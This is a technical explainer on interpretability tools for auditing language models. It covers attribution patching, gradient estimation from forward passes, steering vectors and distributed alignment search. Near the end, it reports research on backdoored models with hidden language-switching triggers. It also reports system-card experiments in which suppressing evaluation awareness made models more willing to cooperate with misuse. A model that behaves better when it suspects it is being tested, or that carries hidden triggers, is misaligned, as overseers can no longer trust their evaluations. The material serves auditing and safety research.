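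This repair needs a separate path for each component. With ten points per path, each head takes ten forward and ten backward passes, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice the compute of a forward pass, so the repair takes about 30 times as much compute as exact patching. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model and call it infeasible, but exact patching of the same heads can still be done.

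Moving all components along their paths together takes less compute, because the number of passes no longer depends on the number of components. It also changes what each score measures, since the score now includes the effects of changing everything else. Zhang and Wang compared this version with ordinary edge attribution patching on six combinations of model and task. It improved one measure of circuit quality in all six and another in only three.

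The Hessian correction keeps the second term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla m\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta .$$

Software can calculate $H\delta$ without building the whole matrix, by differentiating $\nabla m\cdot\delta$ in a second backward pass. Zhang and Wang found that the corrected method took a little under three times as long as attribution patching. The correction reduced the median error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, by 56% to 67% for neuron inputs, and by 2% to 7% for neuron outputs, which already had little error.

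The correction works less well when the patch is large. In the tanh example, it changes the estimate from −0.03 to −0.12, still far from −0.995. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised the error on the top five components from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into smaller steps and correcting each one helps. Three steps give −0.90 in the tanh example, and five steps cut the Pythia error to 18%. On IOI in Llama 3.1 8B, five steps cut the error from 20% to 3.5%, but on factual recall in the same model they cut it only from 53% to 49%.

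Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on IOI in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Either the metric changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimates differ from the exact patches for some reason other than curvature. In the second case, Zhang and Wang's figures would understate the accuracy of attribution patching.

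The low cost of the Hessian correction also comes with a condition. Zhang and Wang describe calculating one product $H\delta$ for all components together and reading off each component's share, which is

$$\tfrac12\sum_j \delta_i^{\mathsf T}H_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

This sum includes component $i$'s interactions with every other component $j$. A correction for component $i$ alone needs a separate product, which takes more compute than an exact patch.

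A later paper that shares two authors with this one uses exact patches for the correction instead. GUIDED-AP, the method in Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, starts from ordinary attribution patching and then spends a budget of 256 exact patches per layer:

1. Patch 64 neurons, chosen evenly from those with small, medium and large estimates.
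2. Find the median error of these 64 estimates.
3. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates, and use the exact results for all 256.
4. Add the median error to every other estimate.

This works because errors on the same prompt often point the same way. In roughly half of the cases examined in Gemma 2 9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign. The 64 neurons have to be representative. Calculating the median from only the neurons with the largest estimates made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

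The researchers compared the repairs on layers of Gemma 2 9B, each with 14,336 neurons. They measured error as the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect, and times are per layer and prompt.

| Method | Error, IOI | Seconds, IOI | Error, factual recall | Seconds, factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| With exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
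| With Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 19 | 1.76% | 19 |
| With five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| With eight-point integrated gradients for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147 | 1.76% | 147 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125 | 0% | 53 |

Correcting 256 neurons with the five-step Hessian method took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. Of the repairs in the table, GUIDED-AP improves accuracy the most for the time it takes. In the main tests, its average error was 17% to 26% lower on Gemma 2 9B, and 11% to 24% lower on two larger Qwen3 models, than the error from patching only the largest estimates for the same amount of time. But plain attribution patching was already within 2% for these neurons, so the improvement is small in absolute terms.

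GUIDED-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct estimates on later ones. For attention heads on factual recall, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%, and the researchers project that it would save as much computation as the initial measurements required within about 500 to 2,700 prompts. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. The researchers had measured mostly heads with large estimates, whose errors may not have been typical.

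### Do gradients give more consistent circuits?

Besides being faster, gradients may give more consistent results than patching, which depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Patching* that gradients are more consistent because they don't need a corrupted prompt. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, takes 100 prompts for a task, each in five paraphrases, and averages the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights over each prompt's paraphrases. Within each layer, it uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these averages. A head scores highly if its layer's gradients point the same way across prompts and the head's weights account for a large share of those directions.

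On tasks in GPT-2 Small, the method matched or beat edge attribution patching and two variants based on integrated gradients. Its ten top-ranked heads on IOI all belong to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers found by hand. The decomposition was essential, since ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than a random order, and ranking them by how consistently the gradients pointed one way was sometimes worse.

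These results show that a gradient method without corrupted prompts can perform about as well as gradient methods that use them, which is useful for behaviours where a good corrupted prompt is hard to write. They don't show that gradients beat patching. The six baselines are a random order and five gradient methods, and none is exact patching. Patching was also the standard of success, since every ranking was scored by patching the top heads and measuring how much the behaviour changed.

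The argument for consistency is also weaker than it first appears. Different corrupted prompts test different contrasts, so some of the variation in patching results reflects real differences between those contrasts. When the variation comes from incidental wording, a forward-only auditor can also average exact patches over paraphrases, though five paraphrases take five times the compute. Gradients can also change with the wording. On simple subject–verb agreement, the differences between paraphrases of the same prompt were 13% as large as those between different prompts, but on a task about coloured objects they were 81% as large.

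The experiments covered only GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The paper describes the method as complementary to patching and suggests using its results to choose what to patch.

### What does an auditor lose without gradients?

An auditor without gradients loses nothing when testing a component they already suspect, because a single exact patch is more accurate than any gradient estimate. They also lose little when surveying attention heads, because even Llama 3.1 8B has only 1,024 of them, few enough to patch one by one.

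The lack of gradients becomes noticeable when an auditor patches individual neurons. At the speeds in the table, patching every neuron in all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would take about 40 to 90 minutes of GPU time for one prompt. That is practical for a handful of prompts but slow for thousands. Attribution patching, which uses gradients, covers all the layers in three passes.

Sparse autoencoder features make the difference larger. Suppose an auditor has an autoencoder for each of 64 layers, with 100 active features per token. A 100-token prompt then has 640,000 active features. In a 32-billion-parameter model, at 0.016 seconds per forward pass, patching each feature separately would take almost three GPU hours for one prompt and about 2,800 for 1,000 prompts. Attribution patching would take about a minute for all 1,000. An auditor could still examine a few prompts exactly without gradients,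 but only gradients make it practical to survey features across a large dataset.

Gradient estimates may also be most accurate for individual features, where the auditor needs them most. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, and the correlation between estimated and exact effects was at least 0.9996. A single feature is usually a small part of an activation, so patching it changes the activation only slightly. They tested one task in a small model, and a few features with large effects could account for much of the correlation, but the result suggests that estimates for features don't have the errors seen with whole layers.

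Gradients also help the auditor decide where to use exact patches. The GUIDED-AP experiments on attention heads used 1,600 exact measurements from earlier prompts for each model and task. Using these measurements alone to estimate each head's average effect gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct gradient estimates, and was less accurate than attribution patching with no correction. A forward-only auditor has no gradient estimates to correct and has to find candidates with group searches instead.

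An auditor who has scored every component with gradients still can't claim to have found every important one, because saturation or cancellation can bring the estimate of a large effect close to zero. To limit that risk, Kramár and colleagues patch random sets of low-scoring components, a check that uses only forward passes.

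## What does it cost to estimate gradients from forward passes?

An auditor with write access can estimate a gradient by slightly changing one number in an activation at a time, rerunning the model and measuring how much the metric changes. For an activation with 4,096 numbers, this takes about 4,097 forward passes, while a single backward pass computes gradients for the whole model. The estimate is practical at one layer and token position but not across a whole model. Researchers have fine-tuned large language models using only forward passes, but their methods change the weights, which an auditor limited to activations can't do.

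### One number at a time

The simplest method is finite differences. The auditor adds a small step $\epsilon$ to one number in the activation $a$ and computes

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} \approx \frac{m(a+\epsilon e_i)-m(a)}{\epsilon},$$

where $m$ is the metric and $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. All the estimates share the unmodified run, so an activation with $d$ numbers takes $d+1$ forward passes.

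The two-sided version steps in both directions:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} \approx \frac{m(a+\epsilon e_i)-m(a-\epsilon e_i)}{2\epsilon}.$$

The two-sided estimate takes $2d$ passes but is usually more accurate. For example, if $m(a)=a^2$, the true slope at 1 is 2. With a step of 0.1, the one-sided estimate is 2.1 and the two-sided estimate is exactly 2.

### All the numbers at once

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes every number in the same run. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, gives the estimate as

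$$\hat g_i = \frac{m(a+\epsilon\Delta)-m(a-\epsilon\Delta)}{2\epsilon\,\Delta_i},$$

where $\Delta$ is a random vector, for example one whose entries are all 1 or −1. The numerator is the same for every $i$, so the estimate takes two passes whatever the dimension.

Language-model researchers often use a Gaussian version, in which the entries of the random vector $u$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

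$$\hat g = \frac{m(a+\epsilon u)-m(a-\epsilon u)}{2\epsilon}\,u .$$

This version multiplies by $u$ instead of dividing, because some Gaussian entries are close to zero and dividing by them would give enormous estimates. The two formulas give the same estimate when every entry is 1 or −1.

Two passes measure only the slope along $u$. The rest of the estimate is random, and the auditor has to average over many directions to remove the noise. To calculate how many, suppose the metric is linear near $a$, with gradient $g$. The estimate from one direction is then $(g\cdot u)\,u$, which equals $g$ on average. Choose axes so that $u_1$ is the part of $u$ that points along $g$. The average squared length of the estimate is

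$$\lVert g\rVert^2\,\mathbb E\big[u_1^2(u_1^2+u_2^2+\dots+u_d^2)\big]=\lVert g\rVert^2(3+d-1)=(d+2)\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

because $u_1^4$ averages 3 and each $u_1^2u_j^2$ averages 1. Subtracting the squared length of the mean, $\lVert g\rVert^2$, leaves an expected squared error of $(d+1)\lVert g\rVert^2$. Averaging over $k$ independent directions divides this by $k$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb E\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}=\frac{d+1}{k}.$$

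*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives the same result. For an activation of width 4,096, a typical error of 10% (a squared error of 0.01) requires 409,700 random directions, or about 820,000 forward passes with two-sided estimates. One-sided estimates need half as many passes. With only 4,097 random directions, the typical error is 100%, no better than guessing that the gradient is zero. One-sided coordinate differences would recover a linear metric's gradient exactly from 4,097 passes.

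Random directions are a problem because they overlap. Berahas and colleagues show that any $d$ mutually perpendicular directions of equal length work as well as the coordinate directions. They conclude that independent random directions offer no advantage for estimating the gradient accurately.

Spall argues for SPSA in optimization over many steps, where errors in successive estimates can average out. Under fairly general conditions, SPSA reaches the same accuracy as finite differences in the same number of steps, with $d$ times fewer measurements. This reduction doesn't apply when an auditor wants the gradient at one fixed activation.

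### How does this compare with a backward pass?

The research group Epoch AI reports that a backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, though the ratio can range from one to three. About half of the backward pass's computation produces gradients for the weights. An auditor who needs gradients only for activations can skip that half, so the backward pass could take roughly as much computation as a forward pass.

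The table gives estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a 100-token prompt. At the GPU speed assumed earlier for patching, each forward pass takes 0.004 seconds.

| What the auditor measures | Forward passes | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of one patch, including the unmodified run | 2 | 0.008 seconds |
| Slopes along 20 chosen directions, two-sided | 40 | 0.16 seconds |
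| Gradient at one activation, coordinate by coordinate | 4,097 | 16 seconds |
| Gradient at one activation, random directions, 10% error | 819,400 | 55 minutes |
| Gradient at every layer and token, coordinate by coordinate | 13.1 million | 15 hours |
| The same, with a forward and a backward pass | Equivalent of 3 | 0.012 seconds |

### When is an estimated gradient useful?

For a single known patch, estimating the gradient is pointless, because one forward pass gives the exact effect.

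Estimating slopes makes more sense for a short list of candidate directions, such as those from a few probes. The auditor can measure the slope along each direction with two passes, whatever the width of the activation. If the metric is roughly linear over small changes, the auditor can add these slopes to predict the effect of mixing the directions. The auditor learns nothing about directions outside the list, where the metric might be far more sensitive.

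A full gradient at one activation is worth estimating if the auditor has more candidate changes than the activation has dimensions. The Gemma 2 9B autoencoder described earlier has 16,384 features, while the residual stream is 3,584 dimensions wide. An auditor could estimate the effect of slightly increasing any of these features with 3,585 passes, whereas testing each one would take 16,384. If the auditor only needs the effects of removing the roughly 408 active features, exact patches take fewer passes and avoid the straight-line approximation.

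### Step size and rounding error

A large step makes the estimate less accurate because the metric curves. A small step changes the output so little that rounding error can hide the difference. If each measured output can be off by at most $\eta$, the bound that Berahas and colleagues give for the one-sided method comes to

$$\frac{L\epsilon}{2}+\frac{2\eta}{\epsilon}$$

per coordinate, where $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change. The bound is smallest at $\epsilon=2\sqrt{\eta/L}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{L\eta}$. For the two-sided method, the best step is $\sqrt[3]{3\eta/M}$, where $M$ limits how quickly the curvature can change.

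Rounding matters because developers often run models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026) gives bf16's relative rounding step as about 0.0078, compared with 0.00000012 for the 32-bit format fp32. A bf16 logit between 16 and 32 can therefore change only in steps of 0.125, with a rounding error of up to 0.0625. If $L$ is 1, the best one-sided step is 0.5, and the estimated slope could be off by as much as 0.5. In fp32, the best step and the maximum error would both be about 0.002.

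This example includes only the rounding of the final logit. The model also rounds its internal values, and Lee found that hidden states in Gemma 4 12B typically differed by 0.3% to 1.3% between bf16 and fp32. A very small change may also be rounded away as soon as the auditor makes it. For example, adding 0.003 to an activation of 1 in bf16 leaves it at 1.

Random directions make the step size $\epsilon$ harder to choose. A Gaussian vector with 4,096 entries has a length of about 64, so $\epsilon$ has to be small to keep the whole change small. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of functions, the average Gaussian estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of dimensions $d$ grows if $\epsilon$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$. Averaging over more directions can't correct the error caused by a step that is too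 large.

Finite differences can still work in bf16. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) compared them with automatic differentiation in GPT2-Large and found good agreement at intermediate step sizes. It recommends choosing the step size on the exact model being used. A forward-only auditor has no true gradient for comparison but can try several step sizes and look for a range where the estimate barely changes. Repeating the unmodified run shows how much the server's output varies on its own.

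A developer could avoid the step-size problem by offering forward-mode automatic differentiation, which computes the slope along a chosen direction during the forward pass. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) notes that this needs no backward pass but takes more memory than inference. It still gives only one slope per direction, so a full gradient at our example activation would require slopes along 4,096 different directions.

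Backpropagation can also be unreliable in low precision. On long prompts, Lee found that bf16 and fp32 gradients were nearly perpendicular in the lower third of two Gemma 4 models but agreed closely in the upper third. The disagreement was much milder in Qwen3.8-27B. The experiments used few prompts and mostly measured gradients for small trainable additions to the weights, but an auditor still has good reason to ask what precision a developer used.

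### Training a model without backpropagation

Zeroth-order fine-tuning uses forward passes to improve a model's weights. In MeZO, the method that Malladi and colleagues introduced, each step works as follows:

1. Generate a random direction $z$ from a stored seed, add $\epsilon z$ to the weights and measure the loss.
2. Change the weights to the original values minus $\epsilon z$ and measure the loss again.
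3. Restore the weights, then move them along $z$ in whichever direction lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the measured slope.

The software can regenerate $z$ from the seed, so it doesn't need to store a second set of numbers as large as the model. On the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B, the best version of MeZO scored within 1 percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. MeZO used a twelfth of the memory but took 20,000 steps, while fine-tuning took 625. On one of the other tasks, MeZO scored 69.6% and fine-tuning scored 83.9%. A later method, *FZOO* (2025), needed about a third as many forward passes as MeZO on average.

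This success seems to conflict with the error formula, since 13 billion weights should make the estimate from one direction almost pure noise. Malladi and colleagues argue that the loss of a pretrained model curves sharply in relatively few directions, so random movement in the flat directions does little harm while small improvements accumulate over many steps. They assumed this because measuring the curvature directly would have taken too much computation. As their explanation predicts, however, they found that training fewer parameters didn't make MeZO much faster.

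Evolution strategies test a group of randomly perturbed models at each step. The usual update adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i u_i$$

to the weights, where $u_i$ is the perturbation, $Z_i$ is the perturbed model's score relative to the group and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used groups of 30 to train all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, a task that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, their method beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that needs gradients, on all seven models they tested.

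*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO did slightly better than evolution strategies in most comparisons and much better on Countdown with Llama 3.2 1B. In *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an improved evolution strategy that gives more weight to informative problems slightly outperformed GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

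| Experiment | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 66.8% | 54.2% |
| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Abdi and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, average of five models, GSM8K | 73.5% | 73.3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from GRPO's results. GRPO scored 14.8% in one study and 56.4% in the other with the same model and task, so the setup probably matters more than the choice between the two methods. Abdi and colleagues also found that as training on Countdown continued, accuracy on an unrelated test fell by about 10% from its best level under the evolution strategy but stayed stable under GRPO. The evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. An auditor who used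 it to recover a hidden capability could therefore damage the model's other abilities.

Evolution strategies can improve a model even when every perturbed version scores worse than the original. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports this for much of training on Sudoku and Countdown with 7-billion-parameter models. All the perturbations have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers the perturbed models' scores by similar amounts, and the remaining differences still show which directions are better. With smaller perturbations, some perturbed models beat the original, but training was slower because noise hid the differences between their scores.

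In their simplified model, the useful part of each update has an expected length of $\alpha$, while the noise has a typical length of

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}.$$

With 7 billion weights and 30 perturbations, the noise in the gradient estimate is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Such an update can improve the model, but it wouldn't show an auditor which weights matter.

All these methods avoid backpropagation, but they require write access to the weights, not just to activations. A developer could keep the weights in-house by making the changes on its own servers, while the auditor sends random seeds and receives only scores. However, a developer willing to do this could also offer an ordinary fine-tuning interface, which would typically need far fewer steps than MeZO.

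## Can useful steering directions be found without gradients?

An auditor who can record and change activations can often find a useful steering direction with forward passes alone, by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average activations on another. Anthropic has used such directions to assess its Claude models. Directions built from gradients usually change the model's next word more, but a larger effect isn't necessarily better evidence about how the model works.

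### Making a steering vector from contrasting prompts

A steering vector is a direction that software adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make one, the auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the conversation is a test, and records each prompt's activation at a chosen layer. The vector $v$ is the average activation for the prompts that have the property minus the average for those that lack it, the same difference of means that can serve as a detector. On a new prompt, the software replaces the activation $a$ with

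$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

at one or more layers and token positions. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. With 100 pairs, making the vector takes 200 forward passes and read access. Using it takes write access and almost no extra computation.

A patch copies the state of one prompt, whereas a steering vector works on any prompt because averaging removes the details that vary from pair to pair. Averaging keeps any difference that the pairs share, though, so if the prompts about tests are always more formal than their partners, the vector will also change how formal the model sounds.

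The auditor also has to choose $\alpha$. A small value may do nothing, while a large one can make the model write nonsense. Adding random vectors of a similar size shows how much of a change comes from disturbing the model in general.

### Training a direction through the target model

Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a direction by training. In the simplest case, the subspace it swaps is a single direction $d$ of length 1, and the swap described earlier becomes

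$$\tilde h = h_b + \big[d\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big]\,d ,$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on a base prompt $x_b$ and a source prompt with a different correct answer.

Training chooses $d$ to minimize

$$\mathcal L(d) = -\,\mathbb E\big[\log p(y_s \mid x_b, \tilde h)\big],$$

where $y_s$ is the correct answer to the source prompt. The loss keeps falling as the patched model gives $y_s$ a higher probability. Each training step needs a backward pass from the answer to $\tilde h$.

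A forward-only auditor with write access could try to train $d$ with the random-perturbation methods that researchers use to fine-tune whole models. A direction has only a few thousand numbers, so the gradient estimates would be far less noisy than for billions of weights. Training would still take many more passes than DAS, which uses gradients.

### Are gradients better for steering?

The most direct comparison comes from Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*. They studied ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters on 15 tasks, such as pronoun gender, religion and the language of a text. Each example has an actual next word and an alternative, such as "she" and "he". The researchers built directions from three kinds of measurement:

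- the activation after the model has read the word
- the gradient of the word's loss with respect to the activation just before it
- the gradient of the word's loss with respect to the weights.

In each case, they averaged the difference between the two words over examples. They also trained a small encoder-decoder on each kind of measurement, but these encoder-decoders detected concepts less well than the averages and didn't consistently steer better.

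The detection score is the worst of several measures of how well a direction separates the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts. The intervention score is the average change in the target word's probability when the researchers push the model toward the concept or away from it. They limited the strength of the push so that general language modelling stayed within 1% of normal. The table averages the scores over eight tasks in two of the models, with detection out of 100 and intervention in percentage points.

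| Direction built from | Backward pass through the target | Qwen 3.5 2B: detection | Qwen 3.5 2B: intervention | Mistral 7B: detection | Mistral 7B: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | No | 96 | 6 | 96 | 11 |
| Linear probe | No | 99 | 1 | 99 | 11 |
| One SAE feature | No | 83 | 5 | 82 | 7 |
| Activation gradients | Yes | 87 | 17 | 92 | 21 |
| Weight gradients | Yes | 93 | 17 | 93 | 19 |

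The main experiment, on all ten models and 15 tasks, gave a similar pattern. Activation differences detected concepts best and weight gradients steered best, but using weight gradients means changing the weights. Activation gradients, which an auditor can use by changing only activations, steered about twice as well as activation differences.

Activation differences worked better than gradients on pronoun gender in Mistral 7B, where they moved the probability by 37.6 points, compared with about 25 for either kind of gradient. Activation gradients also lost most of their advantage over activation differences when the researchers used all layers together instead of choosing the best scope for each concept.

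The comparison also puts activation differences at a disadvantage. The two versions of a prompt have identical activations until the model reads "she" or "he". Drechsel and Herbold therefore had to record activations after the word, then use the resulting direction to influence which word came next, whereas the gradients came from the position where the model makes that choice. To check how much this mattered, they selected SAE features from activations just before the word. The average intervention score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 points, still far below the gradient methods, so timing probably explains only part of the difference.

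Auditors often contrast whole prompts, such as one that describes a test and one that describes an ordinary conversation, so the activations differ before the reply begins. This study doesn't show how well vectors from such contrasts steer. It also measured only the next word, while auditors usually care about whole replies. The paper's title fairly summarizes the average results on these tasks, but those results don't show that activation differences are too weak for auditing.

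A forward-only auditor could also estimate the activation-gradient direction. If $z$ denotes a logit, the difference between the two words' loss gradients is

$$\nabla(-\log p_{\text{she}})-\nabla(-\log p_{\text{he}}) = -\nabla(z_{\text{she}}-z_{\text{he}}),$$

because the softmax's normalizing term cancels. One set of finite differences therefore covers both words. For 100 prompts and the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost estimates, this would take about 27 minutes of GPU time for one layer and 15 hours for all 32, which is manageable for one important concept.

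### A feature can detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour

A direction built without gradients can strongly control a model's behaviour, but how well a direction detects is a poor guide to how well it steers. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied two English-French models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, that contain harmless backdoors. A three-word trigger such as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes them continue an English prompt in French, and another trigger makes them switch to German.

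The researchers trained SAEs on the models' activations and looked for features active at the end of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary training text. Including translation requests helped rule out features that only represent French or German. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of triggers found and equals 1 when both are perfect. They tested control by removing features from triggered prompts and by adding a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger.

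At layer 15 of the larger model, features from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all reached an F1 of 1.0 as detectors. Adding the best residual-stream feature made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French, compared with only 2% for the best attention and MLP features. In the strongest residual-stream run, removing the selected features cut the rate of French continuations on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, but in one attention run with an F1 of 1.0, removing them had no effect.

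Earlier work on the same backdoor suggests why. Early attention heads gather information about the trigger's words at its last token, the residual stream carries this signal through the middle layers, and the final MLP converts it into French output. The attention output at layer 15 can reflect the trigger even though the signal entered the stream by another route, in which case removing that layer's contribution would leave most of the signal in place.

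Suppressing a behaviour was also easier than causing it. In one run, removing residual-stream features reduced German continuations on triggered prompts from 92% to zero. But in the layer-by-layer tests, adding a feature never made a model continue more than 1% of ordinary prompts in German. Antoun and colleagues suggest the models were trained on too little German, which made up less than 1% of their data.

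That explanation can't be complete, because SAEs trained without any examples of the trigger still contained a feature that switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German and another that switched 91% to French. But replacing the activations with these SAEs' reconstructions alone reduced triggered switching to 0% for German and 16% for French, so the researchers couldn't test whether those features carried the trigger's effect.

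These features came from SAEs trained only to reconstruct activations, so whether a feature detects or controls a behavior is a separate question from whether it was found with activations or gradients. An auditor can also run both intervention tests with forward passes alone. However, the strongest results overstate how well the method would work in a real audit, because the researchers knew the triggers, included them in about 1% of the SAE training data, and reported the best of many runs.

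### Why a learned direction can exaggerate an effect

DAS often changes a model's output more than swapping the entire activation does, even though the whole activation contains the part that DAS swaps. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how this can happen. Let $\Delta=h_s-h_b$ be the full change and $w$ the gradient of the metric. If the metric is roughly linear, swapping the whole activation has the effect $w\cdot\Delta$, while swapping only the part along $d$ has the effect

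$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, so one direction's effect can be larger than the total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

In two dimensions, suppose $\Delta=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$. Swapping the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does swapping only along $\Delta$. Swapping along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ gives 1.21, and swapping along the direction perpendicular to that one gives −0.21. If $w$ is $(0,1)$ instead, swapping the whole activation has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still gives 0.5. An auditor who saw only the 0.5 might conclude that the model uses this activation to produce its answer. DAS tends to find such directions because its loss rewards a larger effect.

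The researchers tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began with the final activation before the output, where swapping the whole state reproduces the source prompt's output exactly. DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state swap in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, so that training aimed to match the whole-state effect instead of maximizing the effect, DAS typically came within about 3% of the whole-state effect.

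In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input.

The exaggeration comes from choosing a direction for its large effect, not from using gradients in itself. Summed over the locations where the comparison was possible, swapping along the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, and swapping along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Swapping along the direction halfway between the two, which the researchers hadn't trained, had 2.11 times the effect of whole-state patching.

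Whole-state patching avoids this choice because it involves no learning. A forward-only auditor can use it to check a DAS result that a developer reports. The comparison Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend takes at most five patched forward passes per test pair at each location. But whole-state patching copies everything that differs between the prompts, so it can't isolate a concept. DAS can still suggest which part of the activation to study. Its effects on the output are real, but they show what a change can make the model do, which may differ from what the model does without that change.

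The same geometry helps explain why gradient directions steer well. Adding a step of length $\alpha$ along $d$ changes the metric by about $\alpha\,w\cdot d$, which is largest when $d$ points along the gradient $w$. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° between the gradient and the average change in the final activation. At that angle, a step along the average change would have about 18% of the effect of an equally long step along the gradient. A high intervention score in Drechsel and Herbold's comparison shows that a direction is good at changing the next word, but not that the model normally uses that direction to represent the concept.

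### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic has used forward-only steering to investigate whether its models behave well partly because they recognize tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes four vectors made from contrasting prompts. One pair of prompts described the assistant either as being tested in a simulated conversation or as simply having a conversation. Another pair described a scenario as either fictional or real. The other two vectors came from a varied set of system prompts about evaluation and deployment.

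The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer. They set the strength to 0.1, roughly the strongest setting that rarely produced garbled text. A strength of 1.0 would match the average size of an activation in the middle layer. As controls, they used vectors from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it.

In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, subtracting the testing-versus-conversation vector made Opus 4.6 less likely to mention that it was being tested and moderately more likely to behave badly. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Its overall rate of bad behaviour rose above the normal rate for Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

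In other tests, rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero, as did scores for sycophancy and helping to deceive users. Accuracy on two sets of biology questions didn't change significantly either, so the experiment gave no evidence that the model had been deliberately underperforming on them.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using vectors for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. All three moderately increased bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, but it stayed below the normal rate for Opus 4.6. Deception scores rose slightly because of small changes in the grader's ratings, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, also shows significant evaluation awareness, which it doesn't always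 put into words.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse in Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test, so ordinary tests would make it look safer than it is. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, so the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in real conversations. The blogger thezvi suggests in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the second explanation shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to compare how strongly real and simulated misuse requests activate the direction. Similar activation would support the second explanation. The comparison would require only read access to the model, but an outside auditor would also need examples of real misuse.

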